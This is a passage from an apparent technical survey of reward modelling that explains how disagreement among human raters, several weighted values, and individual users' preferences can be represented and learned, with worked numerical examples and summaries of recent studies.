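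A mean-and-variance model describes each action by an average score and a standard deviation, and assumes that people's scores follow a bell curve. For the lie, the average would be 50 and the standard deviation 40. These numbers distinguish the lie from watering the plants, but the resulting bell curve misrepresents the raters because it puts 38 percent of them between 30 and 70, a range in which nobody scored the lie.

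A categorical model avoids this by giving a probability to each of several classes, so it can put half the raters in the lowest class and half in the highest. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) describes training a model either to predict the variance of ratings directly or to predict how many people choose each point on the scale, from which the variance can be calculated. Only the second method can show whether the raters split into two groups.

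An ensemble consists of several reward models, and the differences between their scores measure uncertainty. If all the models learn from the same averages, these differences measure uncertainty about an action's average rating, not how much people disagree. With enough data, all the models would give the lie a score near 50, and the differences would disappear. To preserve the raters' disagreement, the models would have to learn from different people's ratings.

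All these methods need to predict disagreement about actions that nobody has rated, which may be harder than predicting the average. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analysed physicians' verdicts on whether AI-written health answers met particular criteria. The criterion explained 15.8 percent of the variance in the verdicts, but only 3.6 to 6.9 percent of the variance in whether the physicians disagreed. The content of the answers might predict more.

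Even if the spread is predicted perfectly, someone must still decide how the agent should use it. One option is to penalise disagreement by subtracting half the standard deviation from the average. This keeps the score for watering the plants at 50 and lowers the lie's score to 30. But it can also hurt minorities. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of the admissions chatbot, information about grants has an average utility of 0.12 but a standard deviation of 0.44, so its penalised score is −0.10 and the chatbot leaves it out. The chatbot could avoid this by using the spread to decide when to ask the user, but it would have to ask more questions.

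### What comparisons reveal about disagreement

Suppose the robot can also tidy the kitchen, which everyone rates 70. If people compare the three actions without giving numbers, everyone prefers tidying to watering. Half of them rate the lie above both other actions and half rate it below both, so its comparisons with watering and with tidying each split evenly. A Bradley-Terry model can't fit these results, because it would have to give the lie the same score as both watering and tidying while scoring tidying much higher than watering.

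A mean-and-variance model can represent this pattern by giving the lie a large standard deviation. The usual formula, based on work by the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927, is

P(a beats b) = Φ( (mₐ − m_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²) )

where m is an action's average score, s is its standard deviation, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. If two actions have averages of 60 and 50 and standard deviations of 6 and 8, the formula gives Φ(10/10), or 84 percent.

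Multiplying all four numbers by ten gives Φ(100/100), which is still 84 percent. Adding 1,000 to both averages doesn't change the result either. Fang and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the level of the scores or the size of the standard deviations.

This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as ranking actions by their average minus half their standard deviation, because stretching or shifting all the scores together leaves the order unchanged. It does matter if the robot should ask for permission whenever the standard deviation exceeds 20, because comparisons don't determine how large a difference 20 points is. For language models, people usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons also don't show how the scale for one prompt relates to the scale for another.

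Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, which are thresholds such as 40 and 60. For each action, the model also learns the probability that its score is above each threshold. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to these two probabilities. Then

s = (60 − 40) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = 40 + s·z₁

If 84 percent of people place an action above 40 and 50 percent place it above 60, z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0. The average is then 60 and the standard deviation is 20. There are two equations and two unknowns, so no other values fit. The reward model learns from comparisons and threshold labels together.

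The formula fails for the lie about the hamster because the ratings don't follow a bell curve. Half the raters place the lie above 40, and the same half place it above 60, so z₁ and z₂ are both 0 and the formula divides by zero. Under a bell curve, some people would always fall between the thresholds, but when opinion splits into two camps, there may be none.

In tests on four collections of comparisons with divided votes, Fang and colleagues' method consistently predicted preferences and trained language models better than the alternatives. But the collections lacked suitable human labels, so the threshold labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. AI judgements therefore set the scale, although the human votes still supplied information about disagreement.

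Ratings supply the threshold labels automatically, since someone who rates an action 55 has placed it above 40 and below 60. A developer who collects ratings can estimate the average and spread directly if raters use the scale in similar ways.

### When averaging is the better choice

Averaging works best when most disagreement among raters is error, because a model that learned each person's opinion separately would then learn their mistakes.

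The group's average can be a better estimate of a person's opinion than the person's own rating. Suppose people's settled views of an action have a standard deviation of 20, and the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 30. A single rating then typically differs from the rater's settled view by about 30 points, while the average of a large group differs from it by about 20. If the figures were reversed, the single rating would be the better estimate. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the stable differences between people were larger than the noise, so a person's own rating would usually be the better estimate for those dilemmas.

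Averaging suits everyday wrongs such as refusing to pay a taxi driver, because most people probably judge them much the same way. It may not suit the lie about the hamster, if the raters who disagree about it give the same judgments when asked again. Developers can check this with little effort by asking some raters to judge a few actions twice.

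## How are ratings on several values combined into one reward?

Suppose a household robot is choosing a film for a family evening. It can let the youngest child decide because it is her turn (X), or play the film that most of the family would enjoy (Y). The parents agree that X is fairer and Y is more enjoyable, but they weight fairness and enjoyment differently.

| | Fairness | Enjoyability | First parent (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Second parent (0.3 and 0.7) | Average weights (0.55 and 0.45) |
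|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 20 | 76 | 41 | 58.5 |
| Y | 40 | 80 | 48 | 68 | 58 |

For the first parent, X scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76. That parent prefers X by 28 points and the other prefers Y by 27, but averaging their weights gives X and Y nearly equal scores. A robot trained on the average would treat the choice as unimportant, although it matters to both parents.

People can also disagree about how far an action honours a value, which is a difference in grounding. In the cake example, all five people rated only fairness, so they disagreed about grounding, and changing the value weights could not have resolved it.

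An overall score doesn't show whether people disagree about the weights or about the ratings on each value. Suppose the second parent really has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but thinks it is fairer to please most of the family. If she rates X 46.25 and Y 65 for fairness, her overall scores are still 41 and 68. A developer needs her ratings on each value to tell which kind of disagreement it is.

### A model of grounding and weights

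Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this distinction into a formal model. Each value has an alignment function A, which gives every action a number for how well it accords with that value. These functions together form the grounding. Person j's overall score for action a is then

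scoreⱼ(a) = wⱼ₁A₁(a) + wⱼ₂A₂(a) + … + wⱼₘAₘ(a)

where the weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Everyone shares the alignment functions, but each person has their own weights. The researchers acknowledge that a shared grounding won't always exist, since fairness can mean balanced give and take to one person and an equal workload to another.

The effect of the weights depends on the units. In the paper's example, a driver chooses between a city route, which scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and a motorway, which scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency counts twice as much, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the motorway scores higher despite being slower. But if we measured fuel in units twice as large, the sustainability scores would halve to −1.0 and −0.6. The totals would then be −4.6 and −4.8, and the city route would score higher. Ratings from 0 to 100 have the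 same problem. If raters use the whole scale for fairness but stay between 40 and 60 for enjoyability, fairness will affect the total much more, even with equal weights.

Knowing how people order the actions on each value isn't enough either. The supplement to *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* proves this with a small example. Action A scores 1 on the first value and 0 on the second, and B scores 0 and 1. Action C could score (0.3, 0.3) or (0.3, 0.7), both of which place it between A and B on each value. Somebody ranks A first, B second and C last. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this ranking if C scores (0.3, 0.3), but no weights do if it scores (0.3, 0.7). Ranking A above B requires a larger weight on the first value than on the second, and C then always ranks above B.

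### Learning one agent's weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn the grounding from comparisons of how much better one action is than another on a given value. They express this difference as a strength, using the Bradley-Terry formula, and suggest that developers could calculate it from ratings. An action rated 4 compared with one rated 3 gives a strength of 0.73, and 4 compared with 1 gives 0.95. If a chain of comparisons links all the actions and the model fits every comparison perfectly, its alignment scores differ from the true ones only by a constant, which doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks the actions.

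The second step estimates the weights using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from an agent's behaviour the reward it seems to be pursuing. The algorithm starts with arbitrary weights and finds the policy that suits them. It then compares how often this policy and the observed agent take each action in each situation, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on simulated agents whose weights they had set. In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise balanced professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at any cost). The algorithm recovered all six pairs of weights to within about 0.002, and the learned scores correctly ordered more than 99 percent of randomly chosen pairs of behaviours.

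In the other, drivers crossed part of Shanghai's road network according to how much they valued sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned scores were right for at least 95 percent of pairs, but the weights could be quite wrong. For one driver with weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, the algorithm estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. Faster roads also saved fuel in this simulation, so drivers who cared about time took much the same routes as drivers who cared about fuel. The error did little harm there, but it could matter if the driver moved to a city where the fastest roads used the most fuel.

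These tests were easier than learning from people would be. Every simulated agent combined its values with a weighted sum, and the researchers gave the algorithm each agent's exact policy instead of a sample of its trips. The results show that the algorithm can recover an agent's weights when the agent has them, but they don't show that people combine their values this way.

### Grouping people by their weights

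Giving each group of similar people its own weights avoids the near-tie between the two parents without requiring a separate model for each person. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* tested this on real choices by 388 train travellers in Switzerland. Each traveller chose nine times between two routes that differed in journey time, price, number of changes and train frequency.

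The researchers assumed that the travellers cared about time, cost and comfort. They counted one route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains, without asking the travellers how comfortable each route was. If a route was better on only one of these, the model could rank either route as more comfortable.

The algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict their choices, then adjusts the weights and the shared grounding to fit the groups better. It prioritizes keeping the grounding faithful to the definitions of the three values. Because this process can get stuck on a poor grouping, it also keeps several candidate solutions and makes random changes to them.

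| Model | Choices it fits |
|---|---|
| Grounding learned first, then one set of weights | 75.0% |
| Grounding and one set of weights learned together | 80.7% |
| The same, with three groups | 84.5% |
| One set of weights, with the grounding free to drift | 89.5% |
| No named values at all | 96.4% |

The fit improves as the model gets more freedom to depart from the named values. In the version that fits 89.5 percent of choices, the "time" score is higher for the faster route in only 64 percent of pairs, so it is no longer a useful measure of time. All the fits were measured on the choices used for training. Since each traveller saw different pairs of routes, the model without named values may have reached 96.4 percent partly by memorising the choices.

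Even the faithful versions can be misleading. With a single group, the algorithm put 99 percent of the weight on comfort, which seems unlikely to reflect how people choose trains. The researchers suspect that the model exploited the 28 percent of pairs for which they had left comfort undefined. If so, its "comfort" score also includes other reasons for preferring a route.

With three groups, about 262 travellers had weights dominated by comfort, 88 by time and 38 by cost. The algorithm had no data on why people were travelling, but about 20 of the 88 people in the time group were on business trips, compared with about 8 expected from the overall rate. This is better evidence that the group is real than the small improvement in fit. Shoppers were twice as common in the cost group as on average, but in a group of 38 that means about six people instead of three. The researchers chose three groups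 partly by judgement. Their own measure, which scores groups on how well they fit their members and how much they differ from one another, gave two groups the best score.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents that act over many steps. The algorithm trains a policy for each group and keeps collecting comparisons of the behaviour these policies produce. Each agent indicates which of two stretches of behaviour it prefers overall and which fits each value better.

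The agents were again simulated. In a firefighting task with 15 agents, the new algorithm predicted 96.8 percent of held-out preferences and the earlier grouping method predicted 91.5 percent, but policies trained on the earlier method's rewards were useless. In the worst case, an agent lost 46.7 units of reward by following one of them instead of its own best policy, compared with 0.17 units under the new algorithm. The comparisons gathered before training had not been enough for the earlier reward model to score the policies' later behavior accurately.

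In the second task, 28 agents drove a car while balancing achievement, safety and comfort, which they weighted in 14 different ways. The algorithm sorted the agents into four to six groups and predicted 90.8 percent of held-out preferences. It judged safety correctly in 88 percent of comparisons but comfort in only 75 percent, so it could misjudge a value and still predict overall preferences fairly well.

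### What no weights can express

All the agents in that study had favourite behaviours that a weighted sum could select. Real people may not. Suppose a robot has three options, with these ratings for honesty and compassion:

| | Honesty | Compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the blunt truth | 100 | 0 |
| Tell a kind lie | 0 | 100 |
| Tell part of the truth, gently | 45 | 45 |

Let w be the weight on honesty and 1 − w the weight on kindness. The blunt truth scores 100w, the kind lie scores 100(1 − w), and the gentle answer scores 45. Since the weights sum to 1, at least one is 0.5 or more, so either the blunt truth or the kind lie scores at least 50. The gentle answer therefore never wins, even for someone who cares equally about both values and dislikes extremes. If it had scored 55 on both values, it would have won for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

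Tossing a coin between the first two options, as in Harsanyi's argument, would average 50 on each value, which is better than 45. That average may be good enough if the robot faces many such choices, but a child who asks only one question gets either a cruel answer or a lie.

Weighted sums can't express a veto either. Suppose somebody rejects any action that scores below 20 for honesty and chooses among the rest by compassion alone. She prefers an action with honesty 20 and compassion 0 to one with honesty 19 and compassion 100. A weighted sum reproduces this preference only if one point of honesty is worth more than 100 points of compassion. But she also prefers an action with honesty 60 and compassion 100 to one with honesty 61 and compassion 0, which requires one point of honesty to be worth less than 100 points of compassion. No weights satisfy both conditions, because the exchange rate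 between two values in a weighted sum is the same everywhere on the scale.

### Thresholds, priorities, targets and context

A threshold expresses the veto directly. The robot discards every action rated below 20 for honesty and scores the rest with a weighted sum. A small error can then change the robot's choice, because it discards an action with an average honesty rating of 19 but may choose one with 21. The developer must also decide what the robot should do when every action falls below the threshold.

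With a priority order, the robot compares actions on the most important value and considers the next value only if there is a tie. Average ratings almost never tie exactly, so the second value would hardly ever matter. Treating small differences as ties can leave the robot with no best action. Suppose differences of up to 5 points in honesty count as ties, and three actions score (60, 0), (56, 50) and (52, 100) for honesty and compassion. The second beats the first on compassion, the third beats the second on compassion, and the first beats the third on honesty, so every action loses to another.

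A compromise can score highest if each extra point on a value counts for less than the one before. For example, if we add the square roots of the ratings instead of the ratings themselves, the gentle answer scores 13.4 and the other two score 10 each.

Another approach gives each person a target for every value. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) has a language model score each option on several attributes, then picks the option closest to the person's target profile. With a target of 50 for both honesty and compassion, the gentle answer is about 7 points away and the other two are about 71 away. But an answer that scored 90 on both would be 57 points away, so the method would pick the gentle answer even though it scores lower on both values. Targets therefore work better for attributes such as length, where people can want a moderate amount, than for honesty.

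Weights can also change with the situation. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a driver might usually favour efficiency but switch to sustainability in densely populated areas. They prefer this to replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, because people could still read the weights and see when each set applies. For language models, *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) combines several expert versions of a model, using a small network to choose how much each expert contributes at every layer, based on the text being processed. An expert's share can be exactly zero. This method blends the models themselves instead of their rewards, and the shares are much harder to interpret than one set of weights for driving in town. Context-dependent weights also don't make the gentle answer win, because it loses under whatever weights apply when the child asks her question.

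Weighted sums remain popular partly because they are easy to use over many steps. Suppose the robot scores 100 for honesty and 0 for compassion today, and the reverse tomorrow. With equal weights, each day scores 50, and the sum of 100 is the same as the weighted score of the two-day totals. A rule that takes the lower of the two values gives 0 for each day but 100 for the totals. Anyone who uses such a rule has to decide whether each action must be balanced or only the robot's behaviour over time.

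### Language-model rewards from several ratings

Developers have trained reward models for language models on ratings of several attributes, though mostly attributes of answer quality rather than moral values. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) at Nvidia released *HelpSteer*, a set of 37,000 answers rated for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness. They were concerned that a model trained on overall preferences alone may learn to favour long answers whether or not they help.

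*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) provided a smaller set of 21,362 answers with more careful ratings. At least three people rated each answer from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes, and the reward model learned to predict all five numbers. The researchers then combined three of them:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose these weights by finding which ones best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rather than by asking people how much each attribute matters to them.

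The weights are also a poor guide to each attribute's influence. Coherence ratings varied about half as much as the others, since nearly all the answers were coherent. A typical difference in coherence changes the reward by about 0.3, compared with 0.8 for helpfulness and 1.0 for correctness. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so the formula largely counts one quality twice. As with fuel and travel time, it would be hard to learn from such data how much people care about each one.

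Agreement between raters gives some idea of how far people share a grounding. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, raters reached 0.79 for correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. The project had already clarified its instructions and discarded about half of all the ratings, including those from people who often disagreed with others. The figure for coherence may be low partly because the ratings fall in a narrow range, which makes small differences weigh more heavily.

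A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 88.8 percent on RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, and a larger Nvidia model reached 92.0 percent, the best result at the time. The same Llama model scored only 66.1 percent when trained on the first HelpSteer, which had the same five attributes but just one rater per answer. Since the attributes were the same, better answers and more careful ratings probably explain much of the improvement.

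Nvidia's later work moved away from fixed scales. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) returned to comparisons, and its best models reached 82.4 percent on RM-Bench and 73.7 percent on JudgeBench, two harder tests. In *RLBFF*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead used yes-or-no judgements on many principles, such as clarity or lack of repetition. They argue that differences in how people use a scale are a bigger problem for narrow qualities such as conciseness.

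They obtained these judgements from comments that more than 7,000 people had written about answers. A language model extracted 1.2 million principles from the comments, along with whether each answer met them. The researchers kept a principle only if all the raters of an answer had mentioned something similar, which left about 33,000 judgements on 1,414 distinct principles. The reward model learned to say whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and its reward is

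log P(yes) − log P(no)

The reward is about 2.2 if the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9, and 0 if the probability is 0.5.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, same prompts and answers | 78.5% | 68.9% | 89.5% |
| Yes-or-no principles | 83.6% | 76.3% | 91.6% |
| Yes-or-no principles, with written reasoning | 86.2% | 81.4% | 83.8% |

The version with written reasoning ranked first on JudgeBench in September 2025, but it was the weakest of the three on PrincipleBench, a new test of whether reward models can judge qualities such as clarity and relevance as well as correctness. Wang and colleagues suspect that models trained to reason about mathematics and code give too much weight to correctness.

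Some of the advantage over Bradley-Terry came from telling the model which principle to apply to each category of question. When the researchers told the faster model to judge everything by accuracy, its scores fell to 81.9 percent on RM-Bench and 70.9 percent on JudgeBench. This flexibility helps users who can name the right standard, but the model doesn't choose the standard for them.

The method also doesn't specify how to combine principles when they conflict. When the researchers used these rewards to train a language model, they scored each training example on a single principle, so how often a principle appears in the data acts much like its weight. Clarity, accuracy and relevance were the most common, so they shaped the trained model most. However, people may mention a quality often because it is easy to notice, not because they care about it most.

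## How can a reward model be fitted to one person?

Practical methods fit a reward model to a new user by combining that person's few ratings with patterns in other people's ratings. Hardly anyone would supply enough ratings to train a separate model on theirs alone, because a reward model built on a language model can have billions of parameters.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the new owner of a household robot rates four white lies for morality. Her ratings average 60, while the group's average for such lies is 40. Her own average rests on four noisy numbers, and the group's average ignores her completely. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two:

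estimate = w × (her average) + (1 − w) × (group average), with w = nB / (nB + N)

Here n is the number of her ratings, B is the variance between people's settled views, and N is the noise variance of a single rating. Noise includes anything that moves one rating away from her general view of white lies, such as a slip of the slider or something specific to that lie. If N is 400 and B is 100, her own average gets half the weight after four ratings.

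| Her ratings | Weight on her own average | Estimate if they average 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 44 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 56 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 58 |

With four ratings, the error in her own average has a variance of 400/4 = 100. The group's average, used as an estimate of a typical person's view, also has an error variance of 100. Because the two errors are independent, an equal mix of the two averages has an error variance of ¼ × 100 + ¼ × 100 = 50, so the typical error falls from 10 points to about 7.

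The right weight depends on how much people really differ. Four ratings would get a weight of 0.8 if B were 400, but only 0.2 if B were 25. A developer can estimate both variances from other raters, as long as some of them judged several similar actions.

Partial pooling minimises the average error across the population, partly by allowing larger errors for unusual people. Someone whose settled view of white lies is 90 would probably get an estimate of about 65 after four ratings, and would need 36 ratings in total to bring it up to 85.

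### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model applies the same idea to many quantities at once. It assumes that each person's weights are drawn from a bell curve that describes the population. An algorithm estimates this curve from everybody's answers, uses it as the starting guess for a newcomer's weights, and updates that guess after each answer the newcomer gives.

The Moral Machine, an online collection of dilemmas, is a natural place to apply such a model. In each dilemma, a self-driving car can't avoid an accident and must either stay on course or swerve. A person's choices might depend on how many people survive, how old they are, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and the model gives each factor a weight. A newcomer starts with the population's average weights. If he repeatedly spares a few law-abiding pedestrians instead of a larger group of jaywalkers,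 his estimated weight on legality rises. His estimated weight on age stays near the average until he answers questions that involve age.

The model can also use correlations between weights. Suppose people who are 10 points stricter than average about honesty tend to be 6 points stricter about loyalty. A newcomer's honesty ratings then shift the estimate of how strict she is about loyalty, even if she has never rated an action for loyalty. To learn this correlation, researchers need people who have rated actions for both values.

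### Learning reward features

A developer can list the features of each Moral Machine dilemma in advance, but not those of every sentence a chatbot might write. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) instead learn the features from people's comparisons, in two stages.

In the first stage, a neural network turns each action into a short list of numbers, the reward features. All raters share these features, but each has their own weights. A rater's score for an action is the sum of the features, each multiplied by that rater's weight for it. An algorithm adjusts the network and everyone's weights together until the scores predict the raters' comparisons. The training data must show which comparisons came from the same rater, but it doesn't have to identify that rater.

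In the second stage, the developer stops adjusting the network and fits only the newcomer's weights. Suppose there are two features, and the newcomer rates an action with features (1, 0) at 20 and one with features (1, 1) at 70. The first rating equals the weight on the first feature, so that weight is 20. The second rating equals the sum of both weights, so the other weight is 50. The predicted rating for an unrated action with features (0.5, 1) is then 0.5 × 20 + 1 × 50 = 60.

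Two ratings are enough here only because they contain no noise. If the newcomer had happened to rate the second action 60, the second weight would be 40 and the prediction 50. With noisy ratings, a developer needs to either collect more ratings than there are weights or pull the weights towards the group's average, as in partial pooling.

The learned features have no names, unlike the value weights for honesty or comfort, but people may still be able to interpret them. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for features that people can understand, and found that a small number accounted for most of the ability to predict preferences. This also supports the assumption that a short list of features is enough.

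The first stage needs to distinguish between raters. If half of them like long answers and half dislike them, their preferences cancel out in a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons together, and the model may stop representing length. There is then no length feature to weight negatively for a newcomer who hates long answers. Barreto and colleagues tested this by refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each newcomer. The refitted model did about as well as the original.

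### More raters or more ratings from each?

Barreto and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error on the whole population. For a given model, m raters and n comparisons from each, the difference is at most

[ g + √( g² + 18gm(A/n + B) ) ] / 3m

with a probability that g determines. For 95 percent confidence, g is about 3.7. A is the variance of the error from one comparison to another by the same person, and B is now the variance of the average error from one person to another. The researchers scale the error to lie between 0 and 1.

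Suppose A is 0.04, B is 0.01, and the developer can afford 1,000 comparisons.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

Even unlimited comparisons from the same ten raters would lower the limit only from 0.274 to 0.273, because ten people may not be representative. By the formula, it is therefore better to recruit as many raters as possible and ask each for a single comparison.

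That advice needs adjusting for reward features, because one comparison reveals very little about a rater's weights. The network also can't learn which features divide people unless the data show which judgements came from the same person. To apply the limit to a model that adapts to newcomers, Barreto and colleagues assume that each person makes a further set of comparisons, which are used to fit that person's weights. A sensible plan would be to have many raters each make perhaps a few dozen comparisons. The theory also implies that if everybody agrees, a model that distinguishes between people generally needs more data and predicts no better.

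### Testing reward features on simulated people

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 training prompts, each with two chatbot answers. To control how much raters disagreed, Barreto and colleagues simulated them. They measured 13 properties of each answer, such as its length and the number of adverbs, and gave each simulated rater a liking or a dislike for every property. The reward model was not given these properties and had to learn its own features.

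After 30 comparisons from a new rater, the reward-features model predicted that rater's other choices better than an ordinary reward model did. Its accuracy rose with the number of training raters, and with at least 32 features it hardly fell when raters disagreed more. With only ten comparisons, it reached about 70 percent accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance with the same ten comparisons in their prompts.

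This is a hard test for a language model. Real people rarely have random likes and dislikes for things such as adverbs, so knowing which human tastes usually go together doesn't help the model predict a rater who does. When Li and colleagues gave language models real people's ratings of harmful requests, the predictions did improve.

A second experiment used existing reward models as the raters, eight in one test and ten in another. Each took a turn as the newcomer and supplied 50 comparisons. Reward features matched or beat the ordinary model in most cases. The raters had learned from human judgements, but each represented the average opinion of a group. The researchers also removed every example on which fewer than three raters disagreed with the majority. So neither experiment measures how well reward features would fit an individual person.

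### LoRe and the number of answers a newcomer must give

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling, appeared at about the same time as Barreto and colleagues' model and, as they acknowledge, has the same architecture. It treats each feature as a reward function, so a person's reward is a mixture of a few shared reward functions. "Low-rank" refers to how much this simplifies the table of ratings. With 1,000 people, 5,000 actions and 10 shared reward functions, the model produces all five million possible scores from only 10,000 weights for the people and 50,000 numbers for the actions.

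Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that errors in the shared features shrink as the total number of comparisons from all raters grows, while errors in a newcomer's weights shrink only as the newcomer answers more questions. In the worst case, no method can keep the resulting policy's loss of reward below a constant times √(k/n), where k is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from the newcomer, so halving this minimum loss takes four times as many answers.

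The guarantee for newcomers assumes that the shared features can represent everyone's preferences and that the training raters' weights vary in every direction. If all the training raters cared equally about animals, nothing in their ratings would lead the network to separate concern for animals from its other features. The model might then be unable to fit a newcomer who cared about animals much more than they did, however many questions she answered.

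### Assigning a newcomer to a group

It is simpler to give each group of similar people one reward model. Park and colleagues form the groups by matching each rater to the model that best predicts their comparisons, much as in the study of Swiss train travellers. A new person needs to answer only enough questions to show which group fits them.

Suppose two groups are equally common and a newcomer makes five choices. The first group's model gives four of these choices a probability of 0.8 each and the fifth 0.2, which multiply to 0.082. The second group's model gives the four choices 0.4 each and the fifth 0.6, which multiply to 0.015. The odds are therefore more than 5 to 1 that the newcomer belongs to the first group, a probability of about 84 percent. A simple algorithm assigns the newcomer to that group and uses only its model. A more cautious one could mix the two models' scores in a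 ratio of 84 to 16.

Choosing the number of groups involves a trade-off, which Park and colleagues express in their error bound. If there are few groups, each model averages over people who disagree, but adding groups leaves less data for each model and makes it harder to tell which group a newcomer belongs to. Groups also fit badly if people vary gradually, since somebody halfway between two groups is assigned the rewards of only one.

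### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning, introduced in 2024, replaces the groups with a continuous description of each person. An encoder network takes several of a person's comparisons and produces a short list of numbers, z, and a measure of uncertainty about them. The reward model then takes an action and z and produces a score. The developer can fit the model to a new person by running the encoder on that person's comparisons, without further training.

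Training adds a penalty when the encoder's estimate of z differs from a standard bell curve shared by everyone. The curve serves the same purpose as the group average in partial pooling, so z stays close to the curve's center when a person has given only a few ambiguous answers, but many consistent answers can move it away.

The penalty can also cause posterior collapse. If the reward model predicts the training data fairly well without z, training may leave z at the starting point for everybody, because that minimises the penalty. The model then gives all users the same scores. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, observed this collapse in simulated control tasks. They also note that the encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons from each new user, so a developer who wants to ask 60 questions instead of 30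 has to train a new model.

Barreto and colleagues reported 61.6 percent accuracy for their method on UltraFeedback, compared with a published 61.5 percent for variational preference learning. They matched the conditions as closely as they could, but the comparison covered only raters seen in training, so it does not show which method works better for new raters.

### Learning from an anonymous crowd

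All these methods require a record of which judgements came from the same rater. Many data sets lack this information, sometimes to protect the raters' privacy. In October 2026, Kalra and colleagues proposed a method called P3L that can work without it.

P3L first turns each stretch of behaviour into a list of numbers. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected behaviour's list from the preferred one's. If one rater preferred a fast car to a slow one and another preferred the reverse, the two differences point in opposite directions along the same line. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, can therefore identify speed as something that matters to people, even though nobody recorded which rater made each comparison. P3L keeps both directions along each line, such as "faster" and "slower", as possible preferences.

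A newcomer then answers some comparisons, and each direction's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to those answers. Suppose "faster" gives each answer a probability of 0.9, so "slower" gives it 0.1, while "left" and "right" each give it 0.5. After scaling to add up to 1, the weights are 0.45, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25. "Left" and "right" cancel out because their weights are equal, and the newcomer's reward favours speed.

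Kalra and colleagues tested this on simulated users who each had a single goal, such as driving fast or opening a microwave. The table shows the accuracy on held-out comparisons.

| Task | Questions for the newcomer | One model for everyone | P3L, anonymous | P3L, raters identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a motorway | 30 | 70% | 79% | 85% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 60 | 55% | 94% | 93% |
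| Controlling a humanoid | 250 | 76% | 78% | 88% |
| Kitchen robot, two possible goals | 15 | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Kitchen robot, four possible goals | 180 | 55% | 72% | 78% |

The method also worked for some users whose goals were missing from training. When the researchers left out one of the four users in the robot-arm task, the anonymous version still predicted 94 percent of that user's choices after 30 questions.

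The trained policies were much less impressive. In the kitchen with four possible goals, the anonymous version predicted 72 percent of choices, but the robot achieved the user's goal in only about 5 percent of attempts. With the raters identified, the robot succeeded in 66 percent of attempts, although predictions were only six percentage points more accurate. As in the firefighting simulation, the comparisons may not have covered the behaviour that the robot tried during training. Real users would also care about several goals at once and answer less consistently than simulated ones, so they might need to answer more questions.

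### Thirty labels from one person

*Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) compared individual and pooled models using people's judgements. In the first study, 21 participants watched 50 recordings of an agent moving around a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner, and judged whether the agent acted respectfully in each recording. In the second study, nine participants chose what a car should do in 50 Moral Machine dilemmas. The researchers used 30 of each person's labels for training and the other 20 for testing.

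| Judgement and input | Trained on one person | Trained on everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Respect, positions on the grid | 59% | 48% |
| Car dilemmas, 26 numbers | 79% | 77% |
| Car dilemmas, images | 67% | 77% |

For the car dilemmas, whether it was better to train on one participant's labels or on everyone's depended on the form of the input. One type of network received 26 numbers describing facts about each dilemma, such as who was at risk. It only had to learn how much these facts mattered to the participant, and 30 labels were enough for it to do about as well as the pooled model. The other type received images and first had to learn to recognise what they showed. Thirty labels were too few for that, so pooling all nine participants' 270 labels helped. Pooling also lost little because the participants agreed with each other fairly often.

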